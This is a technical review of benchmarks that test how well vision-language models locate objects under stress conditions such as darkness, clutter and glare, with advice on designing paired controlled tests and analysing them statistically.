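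The required format may also have hurt InternVL3.5. *FindIt* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, looks for the box format that suits each model. With a suitable format, the older InternVL3-8B reached an F1 score of 78.1 on RefCOCO photographs. The wrong format can give a good model a very low score. On a small sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.1 when prompted to give the vertical coordinate first and 5.9 when prompted to give the horizontal one first. Models tend to write the coordinates in the order they learned in training, even when the prompt specifies a different one.

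Wu and colleagues asked every model for the horizontal coordinate first. That may be one reason Gemini 3.1 Pro's boxes score 20 points lower than GPT-5.5's at an IoU of 0.50, although its point predictions are nearly as accurate.

*What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) shows that the form of the answer can greatly affect accuracy on the same examples. Models chose the right object from four marked boxes 53% to 59% of the time, but wrote correct coordinates only 8% to 25% of the time. Guessing accounts for part of the difference, since it would succeed 25% of the time with marked boxes and about 9% with coordinates.

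Wu and colleagues also cut off every answer after 64 tokens, which is plenty for four numbers but leaves little room to reason first. The limit cannot have ruined most of GPT-5.5's answers, because GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the spatial multiple-choice questions (80.3%).

### What an IoU of 0.95 does to the ranking

On target grounding, Qwen3.6-27B leads GPT-5.5 by 14.5 points. With boxes alone, it leads by 19.5 points at an IoU of 0.95 but by 3 points at 0.50. GPT-5.5 also usually boxes the right object, but less tightly.

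The published scores fit a mix of about 45% points and 55% boxes across the two grounding tasks. With that mix, lowering the box threshold to 0.50 would raise Qwen3.6-27B's combined grounding score from 47% to about 74% and GPT-5.5's from 36% to about 71%. Most of the apparent difficulty of RoboStressBench's box tasks is therefore due to the threshold, and a robot that only has to choose the right cup would do far better than the main results suggest.

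Newer models also score poorly at an IoU threshold of 0.95. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports a September 2026 test that used an example object in place of the phrase. GPT-6 Astra's F1 score fell from 88.5 at a threshold of 0.50 to 8.2 at 0.95. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that the same model's score fell from 65.2 to 2.7 on another set of images. Grounding DINO scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on those images at 0.50, with 47.2, but higher at 0.95, with 4.1.

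Rounding the coordinates is enough to make a predicted box for a small object fail. On the 0-to-1000 scale that Wu and colleagues use, shifting the box for a 20-unit-wide cup sideways by one unit lowers its IoU to 0.90.

The labels may also favour some models. For the images they collected themselves, the researchers used Grounding DINO and SAM to generate annotations, which people then checked. Grounding DINO also helped to label Qwen3-VL's training data, so the Qwen models may have learned to place box edges where Grounding DINO does. This would hardly matter at an IoU threshold of 0.50 but could matter a great deal at 0.95.

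Larger models do better overall. The two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models draw tighter boxes and give better points than the 4-billion ones, but they are hardly better at choosing the object to box. At an IoU of 0.50, all nine Qwen models, from 4 billion parameters to 35 billion, score between 79.7 and 83.3. The 27-billion models also beat the 35-billion versions, which use only about 3 billion of their parameters at a time (hence "A3B"). InternVL3.5, however, gets worse with size, probably because its largest version is the least able to write boxes in the required form.

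### Does geometry harm localisation most?

Wu and colleagues conclude that geometry does the most damage to localisation and spatial reasoning, while material and lighting more often affect recognition and the understanding of an object's state. This seems plausible, because clutter adds objects that can be confused with the target and stacking hides edges, whereas glare on a label can make an object hard to identify while its location stays visible.

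However, this comparison is unpaired, because the cluttered images show different scenes from the dark ones and come with different questions. The score for each kind of stress also pools all the tasks, in proportions that vary by kind.

InternVL3.5-8B's scores can be used to estimate those proportions roughly. The model gets almost no boxes right at the 0.95 threshold and about half of everything else, so its score falls from about 50% towards zero as the share of boxes rises.

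| Stress | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.5 | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects | 68.7 | 58.3 | 46.9 |
| Clutter | 42.5 | 33.1 | 24.3 |
| Bent or folded objects | 39.2 | 26.9 | 8.6 |
| Stacks | 28.3 | 21.8 | 12.4 |
| Transparency | 60.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Misleading reflections | 49.1 | 31.1 | 28.1 |
| Whole image too dark | 57.6 | 41.8 | 37.8 |
| Extreme angle | 60.4 | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| Small size | 50.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

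The first four rows all count as geometry, but they range from hidden objects, which are among the easiest cases in the benchmark, to stacks, which are the hardest. By the InternVL gauge, roughly three-quarters of the stack examples and over four-fifths of the bent objects require a box, compared with very few of the hidden objects. The strict threshold therefore lowers the scores for stacks and bent objects much more than the score for hidden ones.

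The threshold isn't the whole explanation, because transparency has about as large a share of boxes as stacks do, yet Qwen3.6-27B scores 60.7 on transparency and only 28.3 on stacks. GPT-5.5 has a similar but smaller gap. Stacks may really be harder, or their reference boxes may be less exact, since the two groups may come from different source datasets.

The separate results for each task are better evidence. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was generally lowest under geometry for target grounding, placement and spatial multiple-choice questions. The last two involve few or no boxes, so the IoU threshold cannot explain their low accuracy. Models therefore probably locate things less well in stacked and cluttered scenes. It is unknown how much of this is due to the clutter and how much to harder questions, because nobody asked the same questions about a tidy version of each scene.

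The other half of the conclusion is less well supported, because RoboStressBench has no separate recognition task. Its closest equivalent is a set of 633 questions about the state of objects, spread over all four factors. Even on these questions, lighting clearly hurt only some models. On planning questions, several models did well under changes in geometry but worse under changes in material or viewpoint.

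The paired subset could answer this question, but its published results combine all the edits. The only conclusion about damage supported by paired data is that the edits as a group lowered the Qwen models' accuracy.

*VLM-RobustBench* tested 15 models under 133 settings of noise, blur, weather, digital and geometric changes, and found that the visible severity of a change only weakly predicted how hard it was for the models. The models answered questions and did not have to locate anything.

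### Repairing the image first: StressDART

Wu and colleagues also tried to help a model at the moment it answers, without training it further. Their method, StressDART, has three steps:

1. A model looks at the image and the question and names the main difficulty, such as "too dark" or "small size".
2. An image editor applies a repair chosen for that difficulty. It may brighten the picture, recover highlights or enlarge part of the scene. If no safe repair exists, it leaves the image alone or changes it very little.
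3. The model answers the question from the original and the repaired image together.

Qwen3-VL-4B performed the first and third steps, and Qwen-Image-Edit performed the second. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 48.9% with only the repaired image and to 49.0% with both.

That gain is about the same as the gain from using a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores 49.7% without any repair. Using the larger model probably also takes less compute, since the editing alone took about 150 GPU-hours, while running all 14 open models on the benchmark took about 48.

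The true gain from StressDART may be smaller than 5.8 points. For 15 of the 16 models, the combined grounding score matches an average weighted 45% for points and 55% for boxes. For Qwen3-VL-4B, that average is about 37%, but the main results imply 32%. If 37% is right, the model's overall score without StressDART should be about 45.5%, not 43.2%, and the gain would be 3.5 points. The scores with and without StressDART may also cover different sets of questions, because the 43.2% is for the whole benchmark, while the paper's description of the computation used mentions only an "evaluated subset" for StressDART.

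Qwen-Image-Edit had also produced some of the difficult images, so the problems it corrected, such as glare, may have been easier to remove than those in photos of a real kitchen. Wu and colleagues did not test a general instruction to improve every picture, so their results do not show whether naming the specific difficulty helps.

A more serious risk is that the editor adds details the photograph does not show. If noise in a very dark photograph hides a cup's colour, an image generator will still give the cup a colour, and the model may then identify "the red cup" with unwarranted confidence. The repair depends on the type of difficulty, not the question, so the editor is at least not instructed to produce a red cup. Giving the model the original photograph as well offers some protection, but added only 0.1 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some correct answers became wrong because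 an edit changed something relevant.

Repairing the image also creates a problem for grounding, because a box that fits the repaired picture is useful only if it also fits the original. If the editor enlarges part of the scene, someone has to convert the box's coordinates back, and if it shifts the cup by a few pixels, the box will fail at the 0.95 threshold. Wu and colleagues report only one overall figure for StressDART, so it is unclear whether the repairs improved grounding or only the multiple-choice answers.

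### Scores of newer proprietary models

Published location scores for the successors to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from ordinary tests, which do not compare results before and after a change of conditions. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, provides the most complete comparison. The October figures below come from its *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), and the November figures come from its *Vision Evals* (2026). All are mAP scores for models that did little reasoning before answering.

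| Model | Date | IoU 0.50 | IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 84.7 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 October 2026 | 82.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 October 2026 | 82.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 84.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 November 2026 | 81.6 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 10 November 2026 | 65.7 | – |

GPT-6.1 Terra leads at the looser threshold and Gemini 4 Argon at the stricter one. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Argon's score at the 0.50 threshold from 82.5 to 85.1, so a limit like RoboStressBench's 64 tokens might lower such a model's score by a few points.

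Qwen3.8 27B, the best open-weight model in Roboflow's overall ranking, is 19 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas the Qwen models led in RoboStressBench. The prompt may explain some of this reversal, because Roboflow asks for the vertical coordinate first, which suits the Gemini models. In *FindIt*, that order cut Qwen3-VL's score from 74.6 to 12.2.

GPT-6.2 Astra has no separate detection score. On 27 November 2026, Roboflow (2026) listed its average for detection and reading text on a newer set of images as 78.0, compared with 71.4 for GPT-6 Astra (65.0 for detection and 77.8 for reading).

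Roboflow's prompts contain only class names. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) used full phrases such as "the biggest mug" for 225 household and industrial objects. It tested 17 models in November 2026, asking each to draw a box around the whole object, including any hidden part. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with an average precision of 72.6 over the ten IoU thresholds.

The same model scored only 12.4 when it had to give a three-dimensional box, even though the thresholds were much looser. Its boxes usually lay over the right object in the image, but their distance was often off by more than the object's own size. An object's size in a single photograph does not determine its distance, because a cup 8 cm wide and 80 cm away covers the same pixels as one 10 cm wide and 1 m away.

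The problem persists even when a model can explore the scene. In *SpatialScout-V2* (2026), also from November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average overlap of the models tested. Its three-dimensional boxes touched 66% of the targets but reached an IoU above 0.5 for only 18%.

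## How to build a controlled test of grounding

A controlled test compares a model's answers on two images that differ in one respect, so that a change in accuracy has one likely cause. To test whether a kitchen robot still finds "the red cup by the sink" in dim light, an experimenter could put a camera on a tripod in each of 400 kitchens and take one photograph with the lamp at full strength and one with it turned down. Nothing moves between the two photographs, so the same phrase and correct bounding box apply to both.

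Separate collections of bright and dark kitchens would be easier to find, but they would differ in more than lighting. In RGBT-GroundBench, for example, the dark scenes also differed in the size of their objects.

### Four ways to make the change

The makers of COCO-O collected images that already existed. This gives real drawings and real snow, but no matching photographs.

Photographing new scenes to order gives more control. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each person a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. This breaks the usual link between an object and its setting, so a plunger is as likely to appear in a bedroom as in a washroom. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of web photographs, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet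 than on ImageNet, while people were right about 95% of the time.

The method takes a lot of work. Workers took 95,824 photographs, and reviewers rejected about 48% of them, often because a worker who did not own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. At 1.5 minutes per photograph and $10 an hour, the wages come to about $24,000.

ObjectNet is randomised but not paired: the cup in a kitchen and the cup in a bedroom are different cups, which makes the effect of each factor harder to measure. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms for one classifier, but they picked those rooms separately for each class after seeing the scores. With only about 40 photographs per class in each room and an average accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best of four rooms more than 10 points above the worst. An experimenter can avoid this by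 choosing the comparison in advance, such as kitchen against bedroom for every object.

ObjectNet also tested whether models could name objects, not whether they could locate them. The reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original experiment for running classifiers on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the object's box. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) adds hand-drawn boxes to 18,574 of the images so that they can be used to test detectors.

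Rendering gives complete control over the scene. *PUG* (2023) uses Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to place chosen objects in front of chosen backgrounds from a short script. *LychSim* (2026), a newer simulator, stresses that rendering supplies perfectly aligned labels, so the correct box is known even after the camera moves. The program can also avoid ambiguous phrases. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a test of spatial relations, marks off four 30-degree zones around the diagonals, where an object could count as, for example, either "left of" or "behind" another.

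The drawback is that rendered kitchens may not look real. In a paired test both images are rendered, so a model's general weakness on rendered images largely cancels out. It does not cancel if the renderer reproduces one condition less accurately than the other, for example by leaving out the sensor noise of a dark photograph.

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, combined real images with three-dimensional information. Ordinary corruption tests often treat every pixel alike, but real fog hides distant things more than near ones. If $R(x)$ is the clear image at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ the distance to the surface there and $A$ the colour of the fog, the foggy image is

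$$I(x) = R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d(x)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the thickness. With $\beta = 0.2$ per metre, a sign 1 metre away keeps 82% of its own light and a door 10 metres away keeps 14%.

To check realism, Kar and colleagues made 200 out-of-focus images with their program, then made the same images with Adobe After Effects, a professional tool. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. This is encouraging, but both versions are synthetic, and the model's task was to estimate which way surfaces face, not to find objects.

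Generative editing is the cheapest way to change a real photograph. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) attempted 5,079 edits with Qwen-Image-3.0 and obtained 4,396 images in 17 hours for about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per image. Each ObjectNet photograph cost about 25 US cents. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the images.

| Method | Realism | Isolation of one factor | Best suited to |
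|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | high | poor | measuring the total loss on drawings or in bad weather |
| Photographing under control | high | good if paired | lighting, small camera moves |
| Rendering | moderate | complete | viewpoint, combinations of factors |
| Generative editing | often high, but uneven | uncertain | background, style |

Edited images can look better than rendered ones. *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (2024) edits images to change an object's colour or the weather while keeping the object's outline. Its edited night scenes scored far better for image quality than those in SHIFT, a dataset of simulated driving scenes. However, an edited image can look good and still contain unintended changes.

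### Can an image editor change only the light?

Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, compared edited images with real photographs of the same change. They put a floor lamp with a round bulb in real rooms and took about 1,000 pairs of photographs, one with the bulb on and one with it off. They then asked six image-editing models to turn the bulb on in the "off" photograph and off in the "on" photograph.

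Some editors also changed the exposure or colour balance of the whole picture, as a photographer might. Küchler and colleagues wanted to judge only where the lamp's light fell, so they divided the "on" image by the "off" image at every pixel. Call this ratio $E_R$ for the real pair and $E_G$ when the editor made the "on" image. If the editor gets everything right except the lamp's strength, which is off by a factor $C$, and the general exposure, which is off by a factor $K$, then

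$$E_G = C\,E_R + K - C.$$

The two ratios then differ only by a constant scale and a constant shift. Subtracting each ratio's median and dividing by its typical distance from the median removes both. Any remaining difference means the editor put light in the wrong places.

When turning the lamp on, the best editor, Nano Banana Pro, had an average error of 0.81, where 1 is a pixel's typical distance from the median. Qwen-Image-Edit's average error was 1.24 and GPT Image 1.5's was 2.34. Errors were larger in areas that received little light from the lamp. These figures exclude the worst fifth of each editor's images, so a benchmark built from every output would contain larger errors.

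Exposure changes affect a grounding test more than they affect this measure, because they alter the image the detector receives. If an editor turns off the lamp but brightens the rest of the picture to compensate, the test will understate the effect of darkness.

Vision-language models are poor at catching such mistakes. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the more realistic lighting, it preferred the real photograph to Nano Banana Pro's version in 48.6% of trials, which is close to chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose images from another editor, Flux 2 Max, over the real ones in about three-quarters of trials, although Flux 2 Max ranked fourth of the six editors on the physical measures.

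For lighting, real photographs may be worth the effort. Küchler and colleagues needed about five minutes per pair, so 400 pairs would take one person about 33 hours. Their existing pairs would make a good grounding test if someone added phrases and boxes. But each photograph merges many exposures to suppress noise, so the experimenter would have to add realistic noise to the dark versions.

### Measuring the editor's traces with a control edit

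An image editor can leave slightly blurred textures or odd edges even where the picture should stay the same. These traces may confuse a model or make the target stand out, as the outlines around repainted objects could have done in ObjectCompose. To measure their effect, a control edit uses the same editor and settings to repaint the same part of the image, but with an instruction to reproduce what is already there.

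*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to redraw the unedited pictures in its examples for a model, keeping the objects, background, lighting and camera angle the same. The ordinary and altered pictures then came from the same generator, so the model could not tell them apart by the generator's style.

In an invented test of 400 scenes, a model's results might look like this.

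| Version | Correct boxes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 320 | 80% |
| Control edit, same background repainted | 304 | 76% |
| Real edit, new background | 260 | 65% |

Judging by the control, repainting alone seems to lower the score by 4 points and the change of background by 11. Without the control, the new background would seem to account for all 15.

This subtraction assumes that the traces do equal harm in both edits. A new background may leave more traces than a copy of the old one, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a different editor. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) ran a similar check on its image-editing benchmark by rebuilding it with a second image generator, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

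A program can also check an edited image for unwanted changes. The method in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) draws a mask around the region that should change, then requires enough change inside the mask and little outside it. It compares colours, edges and local structure, and allows for slight distortions of the whole picture.

That method uses an open-vocabulary detector to place the mask. This would be a mistake in a test of such detectors, because images on which the detector failed might drop out and leave a test that is too easy. Hand-drawn masks avoid this. The check also needs adapting for lighting changes, which should alter nearly every pixel. The program can instead check that the outlines of objects have stayed in place.

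### Is the phrase still true, and can people find the object?

After an edit, two people who have not seen the original should read the phrase and mark the object it describes. If they agree with each other but not with the old box, the box needs correcting. If they choose different objects, the phrase has become ambiguous and the pair should be discarded. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* applies a similar rule to its questions, rejecting any edit that would leave two plausible answers.

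A larger group should then do the whole test under the same conditions as the model, including the same image resolution. Different people should see the bright and dark versions of each scene, because someone who has just seen the bright kitchen will remember where the cup was. If people's accuracy falls from 96% to 90% on the dark versions, some of the cups have become hard for anyone to see. If it stays at 96% while the model's accuracy falls by 15 points, the dark images still contain enough information and the model has failed to use it.

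*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how many items such checks can remove. Its questions are easy for people and are grouped into families of similar questions. Four people answered the original question in each of 315 families, and the researchers dropped the 64 families in which fewer than three were right. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and faulty variants removed another 115, leaving 136 families, or 43%.

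People's scores show whether an item is fair, but not how hard it will be for a model. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation of −0.64). People did best on visual questions, where models did worst.

The phrase, answer format, resolution and any confidence cut-off have to stay the same for both versions of the image. A test that also measures prompt-consistent recall needs to pair every wording of the phrase with both versions.

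### Choosing the kind and strength of the change

Judging by eye whether a change is mild or severe is unreliable, as *VLM-RobustBench* shows. Its 133 settings cover 49 types of change, 42 of them at three strengths and seven that are either on or off. An earlier version gives detailed results for nine models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

On average, the strongest darkening lowered those nine models' accuracy by 1.6 points. The weakest glass blur, which looks mild to a person, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing and bending the image.

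Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded changes at full strength. Some of this loss may come from the answer key, because the questions and answers stayed the same. For example, the right answer to "What is above the table?" may change when the picture is upside down.

VLM-RobustBench scores answers rather than bounding boxes, so its ranking of image changes by difficulty may not hold for grounding. A model can answer that a cup is red without locating its edges exactly, and warping the image moves those edges. The benchmark's main lesson still applies: a test needs several strengths of each change, because two changes labelled "mild" may not be equally hard. Kar and colleagues set their corruptions by computer so that the images were, on average, as similar to the originals as in an older benchmark, but equal similarity does not guarantee equal difficulty.

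VLM-RobustBench also tests each model without any image, which would be useful in a grounding test. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% with none, so the images contributed 48.2 points. Its largest loss, 30.2 points, is a third of its score but 63% of what the images contributed. In a grounding test, the experimenter could pair each phrase with a blank image. A model that always draws a large box in the middle would still get some answers right, and those answers don't measure robustness.

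The change also has to suit the scene. *R2-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 32 kinds of disturbance by where they arise: at the source of the request (a typing error), in the surroundings (fog), in the sensor (blur) or in transmission (compression). Sixteen of them affect images. The benchmark covers tasks in which a model outlines or maps what a phrase, a sound or an example refers to.

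R2-Bench applies the disturbances in the order they would occur, which can matter a lot. Suppose a cup has a brightness of 200, the light falls to an eighth, and the sensor adds noise of about 5 units. Darkening the image first gives a signal of 25 with noise of about 5. Adding the noise first gives the same signal with noise of only about 0.6, which is far too little for a photograph taken in such dim light.

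One language model chooses disturbances that fit a described setting, and a second checks the choice. For an indoor video meeting, for example, the second model removes fog from the list. R2-Bench's general tests combine up to two disturbances, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure. To explain a failure, an experimenter should therefore test each disturbance alone before combining them.

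### Wrong, invalid and withheld answers

Acc@0.5 counts a wrong box and a missing box as the same error, so a test should also report them separately. Here are invented results for 100 scenes that all contain the target.

| Outcome | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct box | 80 | 65 |
| Wrong box | 14 | 12 |
| Unreadable answer | 1 | 3 |
| No box, target reported absent | 5 | 20 |

Accuracy falls by 15 points in the dark, nearly all of it because the model more often draws no box. It draws slightly fewer wrong boxes. In a detector, a lower confidence cut-off might recover some of the missing boxes, but it would also produce more wrong ones.

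Unreadable answers should be counted separately because they may have nothing to do with vision. In *FlySearch* (2025), a test in which models steer a simulated drone towards an object, small models often failed to write the text required to report success. Kelly and colleagues separate failures in a similar way. Of 5,823 failures from 18 models, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% ran into the length limit. Refusals matter more for some models than others. Counting every failure without an answer as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's main score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

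The test also needs scenes in which the target is absent. Otherwise, a model that always draws a box could score well. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 201 such items among its 1,005 difficult ones. In one, the description mentions a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child has short sleeves and blue shorts, so the correct response is to give no box.

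With step-by-step reasoning turned off wherever possible, the best of 25 multimodal language models, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 45.1% overall. It got none of the absent-target items right, where the described object is not in the image, and about 56% of the other 804. Sixteen of the 25 models got no absent-target items right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on them, at 7.0%. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-VL-235B got 5.7% of them right.

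Some of these failures may be reasonable guesses about what the speaker meant. People often misremember clothes, and a helpful listener would point to the child who fits best. In one reasoning trace, the model noticed both mismatches, decided that the description might be mistaken and drew the box anyway. The instructions should say whether a near match counts, and human participants should do the same items under the same instructions.

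Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg phrases, including some altered so that they no longer matched anything. The model's score on GroundingME items with absent targets rose from 0% to as much as 27.9%, while its score on items with a target fell from 38.8% to 33.0% at best. Even if one version of the model achieved both of those figures, its overall score would rise only from 31% to 32%. Reporting only the overall score would therefore hide a large change in the model's behavior.

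For the kitchen robot, the experimenter should also photograph some scenes without the red cup, in both bright and dim light. If the model withholds more answers in dim light whether or not the cup is there, it has become more cautious in general. If it withholds more only when the cup is there, the dim light is making the cup harder to detect.

### Asking more than once

A model can give different answers to the same question about the same image, so an answer that changes with the lighting may have changed by chance. Running both versions of the image several times helps distinguish chance variation from an effect of the lighting.

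Kelly and colleagues did this with 544 questions in the 136 families of four. They tested 18 models in November 2026, asking each question six times. If a model is right $c$ times out of $n$, the chance that $k$ answers drawn from those $n$ are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. The researchers calculate this chance for each of the four questions in a family and multiply the results to get the family's score.

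The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all 16 answers in a family had to be right, they averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. If their errors had been scattered at random, the average would have been about 60%. It was higher because a model tends to get the same questions wrong every time.

Across all models, about half of the shortfall in the stricter score came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. The same distinction is useful in a paired test. If a model finds a cup in all six runs in bright light and in none of six in the dark, the light almost certainly matters, but a drop from four runs to three could easily be luck.

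Humanity's First Exam asks for text rather than bounding boxes, and the researchers selected questions that some model had already failed. Its scores therefore do not estimate how often a model would fail to locate an ordinary cup.

### Does the change hurt one design more than another?

Suppose model A represents one architecture and model B another. Both see the same 400 scenes in bright and dim light.

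| Model | Bright | Dim | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 (80%) | 260 (65%) | 15 points | 81% |
| B | 300 (75%) | 285 (71.25%) | 3.75 points | 95% |

A loses 11.25 points more than B. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the light depends on the model. To see how certain it is, take each scene $i$ and write 1 for a correct box and 0 for anything else. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two models in bright light and $a'_i$ and $b'_i$ in dim light, the extra loss of A on that scene is

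$$d_i = (a_i - a'_i) - (b_i - b'_i).$$

Suppose that $d_i$ is 1 in 75 scenes, −1 in 30 and 0 in the other 295. The average is 45/400, which gives the 11.25 points. A method called the bootstrap then estimates how much this figure would vary with a different choice of kitchens:

1. Draw 400 scenes at random from the 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
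2. Calculate the average of $d_i$ for this new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the averages and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining averages range from about 6 to 16 points. Zero is well outside this interval, so A's larger loss is unlikely to be due to which kitchens the experimenter happened to choose.

Every draw keeps all four answers for a scene together, and this pairing narrows the interval. If the four scores had come from four separate sets of 400 scenes, the interval would run from about 3 to 20 points. Each set would need about 1,250 scenes to make the interval as narrow as the paired one.

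Resampling should draw whole scenes, even when each scene has several phrases. A dark corner can make the model fail on every phrase that refers to it, so four phrases from one kitchen provide less information than four from different kitchens. Kelly and colleagues likewise resampled whole families of questions. If the 400 items were four phrases from each of 100 kitchens, and their values of $d_i$ had a correlation of 0.5 within a kitchen, the interval would widen to run from 3.5 to 19 points.

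In this example, the drop and the retention agree that A is less robust. For two other models, they might not:

| Model | Bright | Dim | Drop | Retention | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 83% | 2.5 times |
| D | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 75% | 1.25 times |

C loses more points, but D loses a larger share of its correct answers. C's errors increase by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.25 for D. The measures disagree because the two models start from different scores, and the floor effect is an extreme case of this. It helps to compare models with similar scores on the ordinary images, or to report several measures and claim an interaction only if they agree.

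This problem doesn't arise when the ranking reverses between conditions. A gets 20 more scenes right than B in bright light but 25 fewer in dim light. Any scale that ranks higher accuracy as better will show the same reversal, so the interaction remains whether the results are compared as points, ratios or error rates.

The crossing needs its own check, however, because it depends on two smaller differences. Suppose that in bright light only A is right in 60 scenes and only B in 40, while in dim light only B is right in 60 scenes and only A in 35. A's lead of 5 points in bright light then has an interval from about 0 to 10, and B's lead of 6.25 points in dim light has one from about 1.5 to 11. A clearly loses more than B, but its lead in bright light is less certain, and more scenes would be needed to settle it.

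More scenes would not show that architecture is the cause, because A and B may also differ in training data, size and image resolution. The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of kitchens. To test the architecture, the experimenter needs models that are otherwise as similar as possible, as GLIP and Grounding DINO were in the comparison on drawings. The experimenter also needs several separately trained models of each architecture, because two models with the same architecture can differ after training. If five models with A's architecture all lose more in dim light than five with B's, architecture becomes a plausible explanation.
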